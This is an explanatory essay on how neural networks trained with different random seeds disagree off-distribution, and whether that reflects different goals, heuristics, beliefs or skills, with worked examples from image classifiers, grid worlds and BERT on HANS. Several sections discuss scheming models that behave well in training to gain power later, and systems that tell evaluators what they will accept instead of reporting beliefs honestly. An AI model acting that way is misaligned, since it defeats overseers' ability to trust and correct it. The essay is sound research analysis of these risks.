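# What disagreement between training seeds shows about the goals of neural networks

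## What do seed studies measure, and what is inferred from them?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly showing the network examples, measuring its errors and changing the weights a little to reduce those errors. Parts of this procedure are random, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. Researchers who train the same network repeatedly with different seeds often find that the copies perform almost equally well on data like the training data but quite differently on new kinds of data. This variation matters to anyone who relies on a single trained model, and it bears on a debate in AI safety about whether training determines what an AI system pursues or leaves that partly to chance.

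### What a seed changes

In image recognition, the seed usually determines the network's starting weights, the order of the training examples, and how the pictures are flipped, shifted or cropped to add variety. In some studies it also selects the training examples. In others it controls less. For example, in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted an existing speech recognition model from identical starting weights, so the seeds could act mainly through the order of the data and through dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

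In long training runs, it makes little difference which of these three choices is varied. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, gave each its own seed and varied them separately, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After 64 passes through the data, varying the starting weights alone produced a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 percentage points, compared with 0.160 when all three were varied together. Jordan also multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 passes, the altered network disagreed with the unaltered one on 5.14% of test images, nearly the same as the 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Training is therefore extremely sensitive to small disturbances, and a new seed does not push a network toward any particular result. Changing the seed is a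 convenient way to draw another sample from the range of networks that one procedure can produce.

### Seed studies and underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes how to turn this into an experiment. The researchers train many copies of a network, changing only the seed or some equally minor detail. They check that the copies perform nearly equally on in-distribution data, meaning unseen examples from the same source as the training data. Then they compare the copies on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a systematically different source.

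One of their experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, some twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its score on the corrupted ones. The team also tested the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. Two copies gave different answers on about 51% of those images, against about 25% on ordinary photographs of the same classes. The 25% figure shows that copies that "match" in a seed study, meaning that their average scores match, may still disagree about many individual cases.

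D'Amour and colleagues attribute such results to underspecification, meaning that several solutions fit the training data and procedure equally well but differ on other inputs. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has endless solutions and favors none of them. Let R(f) be the expected error of a network f on the training distribution, and let F* be the set of networks whose R(f) is close to the lowest that the procedure can reach. The procedure is underspecified if F* has many members. This causes trouble when those networks have different errors on some other distribution, because a procedure that responds only to R(f) can't select the ones that do better there.

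Underspecification differs from a more familiar kind of failure, in which a model learns a bad habit because it improves performance on the training data. Some skin cancer classifiers, for example, learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so one would expect every copy to rely on them. If the copies fail in different ways, the data probably did not force any one of those failures. D'Amour and colleagues therefore look for variation between copies as well as a general drop in performance.

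The pattern persists in recent systems. Ginjala and colleagues trained six copies of their speech model, each with a different seed, on 460 hours of recordings. The best and worst copies differed by 0.04 points in word error rate, the standard measure of transcription mistakes, on held-out speech from the same source, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The copy that did best on the held-out speech did worst on Common Voice. The size of such disagreement also changes during training and depends on model size. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the word-by-word predictions of language models during training. The predictions of different seeds first converged, then diverged, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did.

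### When a difference is only noise

A test set is a finite sample, so some copies will do well on it by luck. To find out how much of the variation is luck, Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best and worst copies differed by 1.4 points on the 10,000 test images. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of copies that scored highest on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, which suggests that their high scores were mostly luck.

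Each image i has its own probability εᵢ that a copy will get it wrong, and errors on different images were almost independent. If errors are fully independent, the variance in accuracy on a test set of n images is (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). For these copies the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. After removing the variation due to luck, Jordan estimated that the standard deviation in true accuracy, over an unlimited supply of similar images, was 0.033 points, so for practical purposes the copies were equally good.

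This explanation does not hold for shifted data. Jordan applied the same correction to 1,000 copies of an ImageNet classifier and found a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on the ordinary test images, but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar result when they compared the variation among the 50 ResNets with the variation expected if errors fell at random among them. The variation on ordinary photographs was consistent with random errors (p = 0.203), but the variation on ObjectNet was larger than random errors would be likely to produce (p = 0.002).

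Some copies, then, really are better than others at recognizing drawings. Jordan reports the reason as unknown, but copies that did well on the drawings also tended to do somewhat better on another set containing many sketch-like images, and showed no detectable advantage on ObjectNet. This suggests that the copies differ in particular respects rather than in general robustness. The explanation for the disagreement must lie in what each copy learned.

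### From disagreement to schemers

The safety debate is about what Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a "schemer": a model that understands its own training and performs well in it in order to gain power later. According to the counting argument, a very wide range of long-term goals would give a model this motive, whereas only a few fairly specific goals lead to good training performance without it. Its conclusion is that, other things equal, we should expect training that selects for good performance to produce a schemer.

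People disagree about whether it is legitimate to count possible goals this way, and Carlsmith has reservations about the strict form of the argument. But every version depends on the assumption that good behavior in training is compatible with many different goals. Seed studies can look like direct evidence for that assumption. Getting from the experiments to the conclusion about schemers takes five steps.

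1. The runs disagree. This is an observation, and the checks for noise serve to establish it. The evidence is good for classifiers and thinner for behavior that matters to safety. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned (2026)* reports tests of open models for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, here on insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly much more widely. Three of the models showed statistically significant misalignment of this kind with one seed and not with the other. One of those missed significance by a hair (p = 0.051), so part of the inconsistency may come from where the threshold lies.

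2. So they learned different solutions. This adds a claim about the inside of the networks. In a weak sense it must be true, since two networks that give different outputs for the same input do not compute the same function. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, mean something stronger, that differences on new data arise from different internal algorithms and representations. They put this forward as a position. Two copies might also use much the same method with slightly different settings.

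3. So they have different goals. This adds a purpose. In a working sense, a goal is an outcome that a system's behavior is organized to bring about across varied circumstances. A classifier that mislabels drawings certainly has some method, but it is hard to name an outcome that it is trying to bring about. *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, asks whether "goal" and "deceptiveness" would vary between runs of more capable systems, and leaves the answer to future experiments.

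4. So training leaves goals open. Here the claim moves from particular networks to the procedure that made them: if the same data and feedback yield systems with different goals, they did not determine the goal. There is also a route to this claim that needs no seed studies. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on behavior alone cannot guarantee an honest AI system, even if the feedback is always correct. A system that reports its beliefs and one that predicts which answers the evaluators will accept can do equally well throughout training. The theorem rules out a guarantee. It gives no estimate of how often the dishonest system would result.

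5. So schemers are among the likely outcomes. This adds both a specific kind of goal and a probability. Runs could differ in their goals and still vary only among harmless ones, so the counting argument has to supply what the experiments do not. Carlsmith makes little use of seed studies, in fact. They appear in a footnote about whether the path of training affects the result, as some evidence that a model's starting weights matter.

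### Four explanations of disagreement

Inferring different goals from different solutions is the doubtful step, because a difference in goals is only one of several things that could make two runs disagree. Suppose two house-sitters, Ada and Ben, look after neighboring houses through a dry June. Both water the porch pots every evening, and the owners, who watch by camera, see no difference between them. On the first day of heavy rain, Ada waters the pots and Ben does not.

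Ada and Ben may have different goals. Perhaps Ada wants the plants to thrive, so she waters them because the porch roof keeps the rain off. Perhaps Ben wants the owners' approval, so he doesn't water them because the storm has knocked out the camera. Both are competent, and in June their goals called for the same behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the title phrase for cases where an AI system stays capable in a new situation but acts as if it had a goal its designers didn't intend.

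They may instead follow different heuristics, which are fixed rules that worked in June but don't aim at any outcome. Ada waters at six o'clock, and Ben waters whenever the garden path is dry. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes a close parallel, in which networks learned from data that fit both a counting rule and a hierarchical rule. Transformers, the design behind current language models, learned different rules depending on the seed and other settings.

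Or they may have different world models, which are accounts of how their actions affect their surroundings. Both want the plants to thrive, but Ben believes that the rain has already watered them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* separates the part of a planning AI system that predicts the results of actions from the part that evaluates those results. If the evaluation is wrong, better predictions can make matters worse, because the system then plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

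Finally, they may differ in their capabilities. Ben wants the plants to thrive and knows that they are dry, but he cannot get to his watering can because damp has swollen the shed door shut. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, found differences of this kind when they trained small language models to add numbers, with 200 seeds per model size. When tested on longer numbers than any in training, the copies at many sizes fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

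We can't tell from the rainy day alone which explanation is right, and more than one may be. Changing the circumstances one at a time would help. If Ben waters the pots once someone forces open the shed door, he lacked only the means. If he waters them once he hears about the porch roof, he had a false belief. If only repairing the camera gets him to water them, approval becomes a plausible goal. Even then, he might be following a rule to water whenever the camera's light is on.

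## When does a difference in behavior count as a difference in goals?

Researchers define goals in several ways, so even a full record of what Ada and Ben do in every kind of weather might not settle whether their goals differ. Some definitions depend only on what a system does, while others require something inside the system that represents the outcome it aims at. The same two networks can therefore differ in goals under one definition and only in heuristics under another.

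To compare the definitions, suppose a network moves one cell at a time around an empty square room, and training rewards it for reaching a piece of cheese. It always starts in the lower left corner, facing up, and the cheese is always in the upper right corner. Training with three different seeds produces three networks, which all go up the left wall and then along the top wall to the cheese. Researchers then move the cheese and vary the starting cell.

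- The Cheese copy takes a shortest route to the cheese, wherever it is.
- The Corner copy takes a shortest route to the upper right corner and stays there.
- The Wall copy goes straight ahead until it meets a wall, turns right and carries on, so it circles the room and passes through the corner on every lap.

### Agents and devices

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) treats the question as a statistical one. Its method comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Any system can be described as an agent, by naming something it optimizes, or as a device, by giving a rule that leads from what it observes to what it does. The method compares how probable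 each kind of description makes the system's behavior.

Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the record of where a system went and what moves it made. A reward function R assigns values to what happens, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would produce τ. The prior η_agt(R) is the weight that R gets before anyone looks at the behavior. Adding up over all the candidate reward functions gives the agent mixture, and adding up over all the candidate rules d gives the device mixture:

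p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

A network undergoes goal misgeneralization, on this definition, if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. Bayes' rule then shows which reward function it appears to pursue:

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

After a few runs from different starting squares, nearly all of this posterior weight would fall on the upper right corner for the Corner copy and on the cheese for the Cheese copy, so the two copies would have different goals.

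Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They scripted the trajectories, so they were testing the formula, not trained networks. The candidate goals were every accessible square and the reward's current position, all weighted equally. The candidate devices chose each move based on the kind of square directly ahead. Both the goal-directed systems and the devices could make mistakes, with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1.

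| Scripted behavior | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower score means that the description made the behavior more probable. The second row matches the Corner copy. Its gap of 15.9, read as a difference in natural logarithms, means that the goal-based descriptions made the behavior about eight million times as probable as the rules did. The third row is a capability failure, where the rules scored slightly better. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, the probability of being an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). The rounded scores of 72 and 69 give about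 0.05, so the reported 0.0674 presumably comes from the unrounded scores.

Guessing at random among four moves for 50 steps, the length of the random walks in this test, would score 50 × ln 4, or about 69. The rules also scored 69, so they explained the walks no better than guessing, and "device" won only because no goal explained them either. A system that does follow a simple rule can get the same label. In a small grid world of their own, Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle so that it turned whenever it faced a wall. The rules won clearly, scoring 20.09 against 45.55 for the goals. A low probability of being an agent can therefore indicate either a heuristic or a lack of skill, and the device score is needed to tell which.

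### Which goals are on the list

The triangle didn't count as an agent partly because the only candidate goals were four balloons in fixed positions, and following walls was a poor way to reach any of them. Orseau and colleagues admit that one is tempted to say that it "wants to avoid walls", but they find that the temptation fades once one sees how simple the rule is. If someone added a fifth goal that predicted the turns as well as the rule did, and weighted all five goals equally, the new goal would start with a penalty of only ln 5, or about 1.6, and the triangle could then be classified as an agent. The general definition permits such a goal because it lets a reward function depend on the move as well as the position. The list could therefore include a function that rewards right turns at walls, which would give the Wall copy a goal.

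The list of devices matters equally. If it includes every rule that a computer could follow, it also includes a program that can carry out any agent description, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed amount to the description's length. Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior that penalizes rules for the computing time they need. This prior can favor agents so strongly that everything looks like one, and they suggest correcting this by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal's description. They present the result as a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's background knowledge.

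Whether a system counts as an agent also doesn't depend on how it works internally. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves reacts to the board without searching ahead, but it is still natural to describe it as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights. By the same reasoning, the Corner copy could qualify as an agent even if it only stored a move for each square.

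The method is mostly impractical for real networks. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable.

### Skill without the intended goal

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without using priors. A system's behavior is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view it as performing that task well there. The system is capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of what its designers intended but behaves consistently with some other goal.

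The condition about capability affects how we classify the Corner copy. If brief further training sends it to the cheese, it already had the skill and was using it for something else. If the further training takes as long as training a new network, the copy may never have learned to recognize cheese, and its trip to the corner is then a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues would call both cases goal misgeneralization.

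Several goals can fit the same behavior, and none of them needs an internal representation. During training, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" both fit the behavior of all three copies. The copies therefore have the same goals in training and different goals in the new setting. On this definition, it makes no sense to ask which goal a copy had all along. This weakens the idea that new kinds of input reveal a goal that training had already installed.

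The definition also covers behavior that looks more like a habit than a goal. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities. Each example showed the model's questions about the missing values, followed by its answer. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" They describe its misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. By that standard, the Wall copy perfectly performs the task of circling the room along the walls. Shah and colleagues require the task to be "non-trivial", but they give no test for triviality.

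### How well a goal predicts behavior

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turn the yes-or-no question into a score. They start from a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome, and ask how well the assumption that a system is optimizing U predicts what it does. Since a system may pursue a goal clumsily, they allow for every level of competence. For a single decision, the predicted probability of choosing d in situation s is

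π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

where E[U | d, s] is the utility to expect from that choice. When β is 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. The score is the average of ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n), where n is the number of options and β takes whatever value makes the average highest. It measures how much better the goal predicts behavior than guessing does.

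In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its moves has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69.

The same arithmetic works for the Cheese and Corner copies if we reduce the room to a choice between left and right. In training, the cheese is always on the right and both copies always go right. "Cheese" and "right-hand end" each score 0.69 for each copy, so the scores can't distinguish the two goals. If the cheese instead appears on either side equally often, the Cheese copy scores 0.69 for cheese and 0 for the right-hand end, and the Corner copy scores the reverse. This is about as clear a difference in goals as a behavioral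 measure can show, but it can't be seen in the training data.

The Wall copy falls in between. Take a utility function that rewards squares beside a wall. As the copy moves along a wall, it can stay beside it by moving forward, moving back, or moving into the wall, which leaves it in place. The goal therefore narrows four options to three, which gives a score of about 0.29 per move out of a possible 1.39. The score would rise to the maximum if the utility function could reward the turns themselves. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system with fixed responses is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions if the utility functions are flexible enough. They avoid this by leaving actions out of the outcomes, and mention a penalty on complicated utility functions as an alternative. Leaving actions out is still the modeler's choice, but there is a reason for it, since a goal in the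 ordinary sense concerns what actions bring about.

The score measures evidence of a goal, so a system that has a goal can still score low. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world from one square to four, the score of an agent that behaved perfectly fell, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded by accident. A low score may also mean that nobody measured the outcome the system was pursuing. Two nearly identical policies can receive very different scores if a different first move takes them into different parts of the environment, which is a problem for seed studies because they compare nearly identical copies. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal would keep predicting behavior when circumstances change, while a spurious one would fail, but they leave that test to future work.

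### Goals as internal representations

When applied to the room, all of these behavioral definitions can mistake a false belief for a goal. The Corner copy might be pursuing the cheese but have a faulty internal map that still shows the cheese in the corner. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a drone that delivers a pizza into traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the destination. Someone who saw only the flight path could conclude that the drone was aiming for the highway. The general form of the agents-and-devices method allows an agent to have an imperfect model of its environment, but the grid-world calculations assume that the agent knows the true layout.

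Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate a model's goals from its beliefs. They gave a language model a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a marked square. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to reconstruct the map as the model represented it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been sensible moves on an inaccurate map. This evidence is only suggestive, because the reconstructed maps were blurry, and editing the activity in a single layer at the points the probes had read did not change the model's moves.

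Other writers define goals in a way that requires internal representation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* attributes such goals to a system if it regularly chooses actions by predicting which will bring about the outcomes it favors. The clearest example is PlaNet, which has separate learned parts for estimating its present situation, predicting what its actions will do and predicting reward. A single network might do the same implicitly. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly defines desires as representations of a target state, or as rankings of possible states.

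On this view, the Corner copy has the goal of reaching the corner if it represents the corner as an outcome and picks moves by predicting which ones lead there. If it only stores a move for each square, it has a heuristic, even if it takes the same path. So two copies may behave identically even though only one of them has a goal. Copies that share a goal may also behave differently because their maps differ.

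An intermediate test is whether a system would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. *discovering agents*, a page on the forum LessWrong, quotes such a definition. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. In the cheese room, one could swap the controls so that "up" moves the network down. Most networks trained by reward would need retraining to cope, so the definition treats the training process as the agent. Each of the three copies would have a goal of its own only if it adapted without retraining.

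### Is there a fact about what a system's goal is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that none of these approaches measures an objective property. Some of their examples concern goals a system can't achieve. If a maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way as any of looking for it. A stone that wanted cheese would behave like any other stone. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their score is zero for any outcome a system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the goal is absent. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues also warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that a system lacks it. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that a measure adjusted for what a system can do could help with the stone. Still, two seeds might differ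 in goals that neither can act on in any available test, and their behavior in those tests would not reveal the difference.

Their objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, cheese today, or an end to its hunger. Any goal of bringing about certain facts can be made more specific by adding another fact, and behavior will often fit both versions. The Corner copy might aim for the upper right corner, or for the upper right corner in rooms of this size.

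To show that two networks trained from different seeds have different goals, it is enough to find a situation in which they competently pursue different outcomes. We don't need to state exactly what either goal is. Counting goals is harder, because we can split any goal into as many finer ones as we like by adding conditions. The number of goals that fit the training data therefore depends on how finely we describe them, and anyone who wants to turn that number into a probability needs a reason for choosing a particular level of detail.

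Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that inspecting a network's internals will reveal its goals. Different systems can realize the same goal in different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse searches for cheese but represents it only as something yellow. They criticize *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which proposes to measure goal-directedness from a network's internals. To show the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights, and these did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

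The experiment gives only limited support for that conclusion. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the failure may be due to the classifiers they used. Sorting points into two classes hardly involves a goal, and goals are hard to identify from weights because many arrangements of weights compute the same function. Arghal and colleagues read their maps from internal activity instead.

Another claim is that goal-directedness depends on the observer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", and a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior. Separating meaningful goals from empty ones therefore requires a principle that does not come from the behavior itself. *Formalising the intentional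 stance 2* (2025) even questions whether it is possible in principle to sort systems into agents and devices the way Orseau and colleagues propose.

The best reply is that the answer is relative but can still be useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and ties it to a stated set of candidate objectives. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice between frames. To compare seeds this way, researchers would fix the candidate goals and rules in advance, use the same ones for every copy, and prefer the description that best predicts behavior in situations that weren't used to choose it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Their critique rules out talk of a network's one true goal, but a claim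 that two copies differ in goals relative to a stated set of candidates can still be right or wrong.

### Which definitions let two seeds differ in goal?

| Definition | Cheese copy and Corner copy | Cheese copy and Wall copy |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, with squares as the candidate goals | Different goals | A goal and a heuristic |
| Shah and colleagues | Different goals, if a little tuning would send the Corner copy to the cheese | Different goals, if a little tuning would send the Wall copy to the cheese |
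| MacDermott and colleagues, with utility depending only on position | Different goals | A strong score for a goal and a weak one |
| Internally represented goals | Different goals only if both choose moves by predicted outcomes and favor different ones | A goal at most in the Cheese copy |
| Adaptation to changed effects | No goals unless the copies adapt without retraining | No goals unless the copies adapt without retraining |

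In the working sense of "goal", the Corner copy has one because it reaches the corner from anywhere and stays there. The Wall copy walks through the corner and out again, so it follows a heuristic. Like the other behavioral definitions, the working sense can't rule out that the Corner copy's goal is to reach the cheese and that it represents the cheese's location incorrectly.

The behavioral definitions are too weak for the argument about schemers. A schemer has to predict outcomes and choose its actions based on those predictions. Two seeds can differ in goals by the definition of Shah and colleagues, or that of Langosco and colleagues, even if neither network does this.

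## Do language models that disagree follow different rules or differ in skill?

We knew in advance what each copy did in the cheese room, but researchers have to infer what real networks do from test results, and the same low score can have several causes. In the best-known example, copies of a language model that agree on most ordinary sentences can disagree about whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor".

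### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is tiny by current standards. It learned general patterns of English by filling in missing words in a large body of text. Researchers adapt it to a particular task with a short period of further training, called fine-tuning.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on natural language inference, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither. Every copy started with the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples, taken from the MNLI dataset. The copies differed only in the order of those examples and in the starting weights of the classifier, a small final layer that produces the label.

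On unseen MNLI examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, there were 6,526 that all 100 copies got right and 526 that all 100 got wrong.

The team then tested the copies on HANS, a set of template-generated sentence pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen designed it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) to expose heuristics that work on common examples but fail on harder ones. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), none of the leading models could solve the hard cases when HANS appeared.

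HANS tests for three heuristics. The lexical-overlap heuristic is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. It gives the wrong answer in the example of the doctor and the lawyer, but in MNLI it is often right and almost never wrong, so a copy that follows it is rarely penalized for it in training. The subsequence heuristic is to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of words inside it, and the constituent heuristic is to assume the same of any complete grammatical unit. For each heuristic, HANS has valid pairs, where the first sentence implies the second, and invalid pairs, where it does not.

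The copies agreed in five of these six categories. They were nearly always right on the valid pairs (93% to 100% correct) and mostly wrong on the invalid subsequence pairs (1% to 14%) and the invalid constituent pairs (3% to 24%). Their scores varied widely only on the invalid overlap pairs, from 5% to 55%. Accuracy on subject-object swaps, like the doctor and the lawyer, ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%.

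Some of the agreement comes from averaging over different sentence types. Within the invalid constituent pairs, for example, scores on sentences like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which does not imply that the senators ran, ranged from 14% to 70% across copies. But much of the agreement also holds within a single sentence type. On invalid pairs with a passive verb, no copy scored above 4%. Training pushed every copy toward the heuristics, and the seed mainly affected how often a copy departed from them.

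### What a low score can mean

McCoy and colleagues counted "contradiction" and "neither" as one answer on HANS, so guessing would score 50%. A copy that scores 0% on the swaps answers "entailment" every time rather than guessing. There are at least three possible reasons for this.

A model that wrongly answers "entailment" may be following the overlap rule even though it could tell the subject from the object. It may never have learned the grammar the task requires, which would be a capability failure. Or it may detect that the two sentences differ in meaning but have too low a threshold for answering "entailment". Raising the threshold slightly would then correct many of its answers without teaching it any new grammar.

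*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tests whether BERT lacks knowledge of grammar or has it but doesn't use it. If BERT already extracts the grammar but MNLI examples rarely show that it matters, a few examples of one construction should be enough to make BERT use it, and the improvement should spread to other constructions. If BERT lacks the grammar, it should need many examples of each construction, and learning one should help little with the others.

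They paired sentences from MNLI with versions in which the subject and object were swapped, and labeled the pairs as not entailed. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to the 297,000 training examples and fine-tuned 15 new copies for each amount. The 100 earlier copies served as the baseline.

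Average accuracy on the swaps rose from 19% to 53% with 101 added pairs and to 100% with 405, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding pairs of scrambled sentences with random labels brought no improvement, so showing the model that shared words can be misleading wasn't enough. The table gives results for all the overlap constructions.

| Construction | Invalid pairs, range over 100 copies | Invalid pairs, average | Invalid pairs, with 1,215 added | Valid pairs, average | Valid pairs, with 1,215 added |
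|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0–66% | 19% | 100% | none | none |
| Prepositional phrase | 4–76% | 41% | 89% | 100% | 86% |
| Relative clause | 9–67% | 33% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Conjunction | 12–72% | 45% | 81% | 83% | 66% |
| Passive | 0–4% | 1% | 13% | 100% | 67% |

The improvement on relative clauses and prepositional phrases is the main evidence that BERT had knowledge it wasn't using. The added pairs were meant to teach swaps, and a few hundred examples would hardly be enough to teach the grammar of several other constructions from scratch. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT had learned much of this grammar in pretraining but did not apply it. They accept that BERT may lack the knowledge needed for passives.

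If that is right, many of the 100 copies differ in the rule they apply, because all of them started with the same grammatical knowledge. However, Min and colleagues trained new copies on different data rather than further training a copy that scored 0%. Their result shows what was available in the shared starting weights, but a particular copy might have lost some of it during fine-tuning. The weights of all 100 original copies are public, so a more direct test could give the worst and best of them the same few examples and compare how quickly they improve.

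### Has the threshold moved?

The last two columns of the table show that the added pairs also made the models reject valid inferences they had previously accepted. A model that just answers "entailment" less often will do better on invalid pairs and worse on valid ones, even if it is no better at telling them apart.

Signal detection theory offers a rough way to separate the two effects. Let H be the share of valid pairs that a model accepts as entailment, and F the share of invalid pairs that it accepts. Suppose that the model gives each pair a score and accepts those above a threshold, and that the scores of valid and invalid pairs follow normal curves of equal width. The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is

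d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the threshold changes H and F but leaves d′ the same.

For the overlap pairs other than swaps, the 1,215 added examples lowered the rate of "entailment" answers from 0.96 to 0.77 on valid pairs (H) and from 0.70 to 0.34 on invalid pairs (F), so d′ fell from 1.23 to 1.15. By this measure, the models became more reluctant to answer "entailment" but no better at separating valid from invalid pairs.

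The results behind this average differ between constructions. For conjunctions, d′ rose from 0.83 to 1.29, so the models got better at those. For passives, they ended up accepting 87% of the invalid pairs and only 67% of the valid ones. The two nouns change places in these valid pairs ("The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors") but keep their order in the invalid ones. The models may have partly replaced one heuristic with another that treats a change in noun order as a sign of no entailment. The new heuristic would also produce a perfect score on the swaps, but it would not explain the improvement on conjunctions, where the nouns keep their order in the invalid pairs too. There is therefore still some evidence for unused grammar, but it is weaker than the scores on invalid pairs suggest.

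The same calculation gives a different result for the original 100 copies. Different seeds probably did produce copies that differ in how well they separate valid from invalid overlap pairs. The worst copy accepted 95% of the invalid pairs, and no copy accepted more than 98% of the valid ones, so the worst copy's d′ was at most 0.41. The best copy accepted 45% of the invalid pairs, and no copy accepted fewer than 93% of the valid ones, so the best copy's d′ was at least 1.60. If the two had differed only in their thresholds, the best copy would have accepted at most about 61% of the valid pairs, but it accepted at least 93%.

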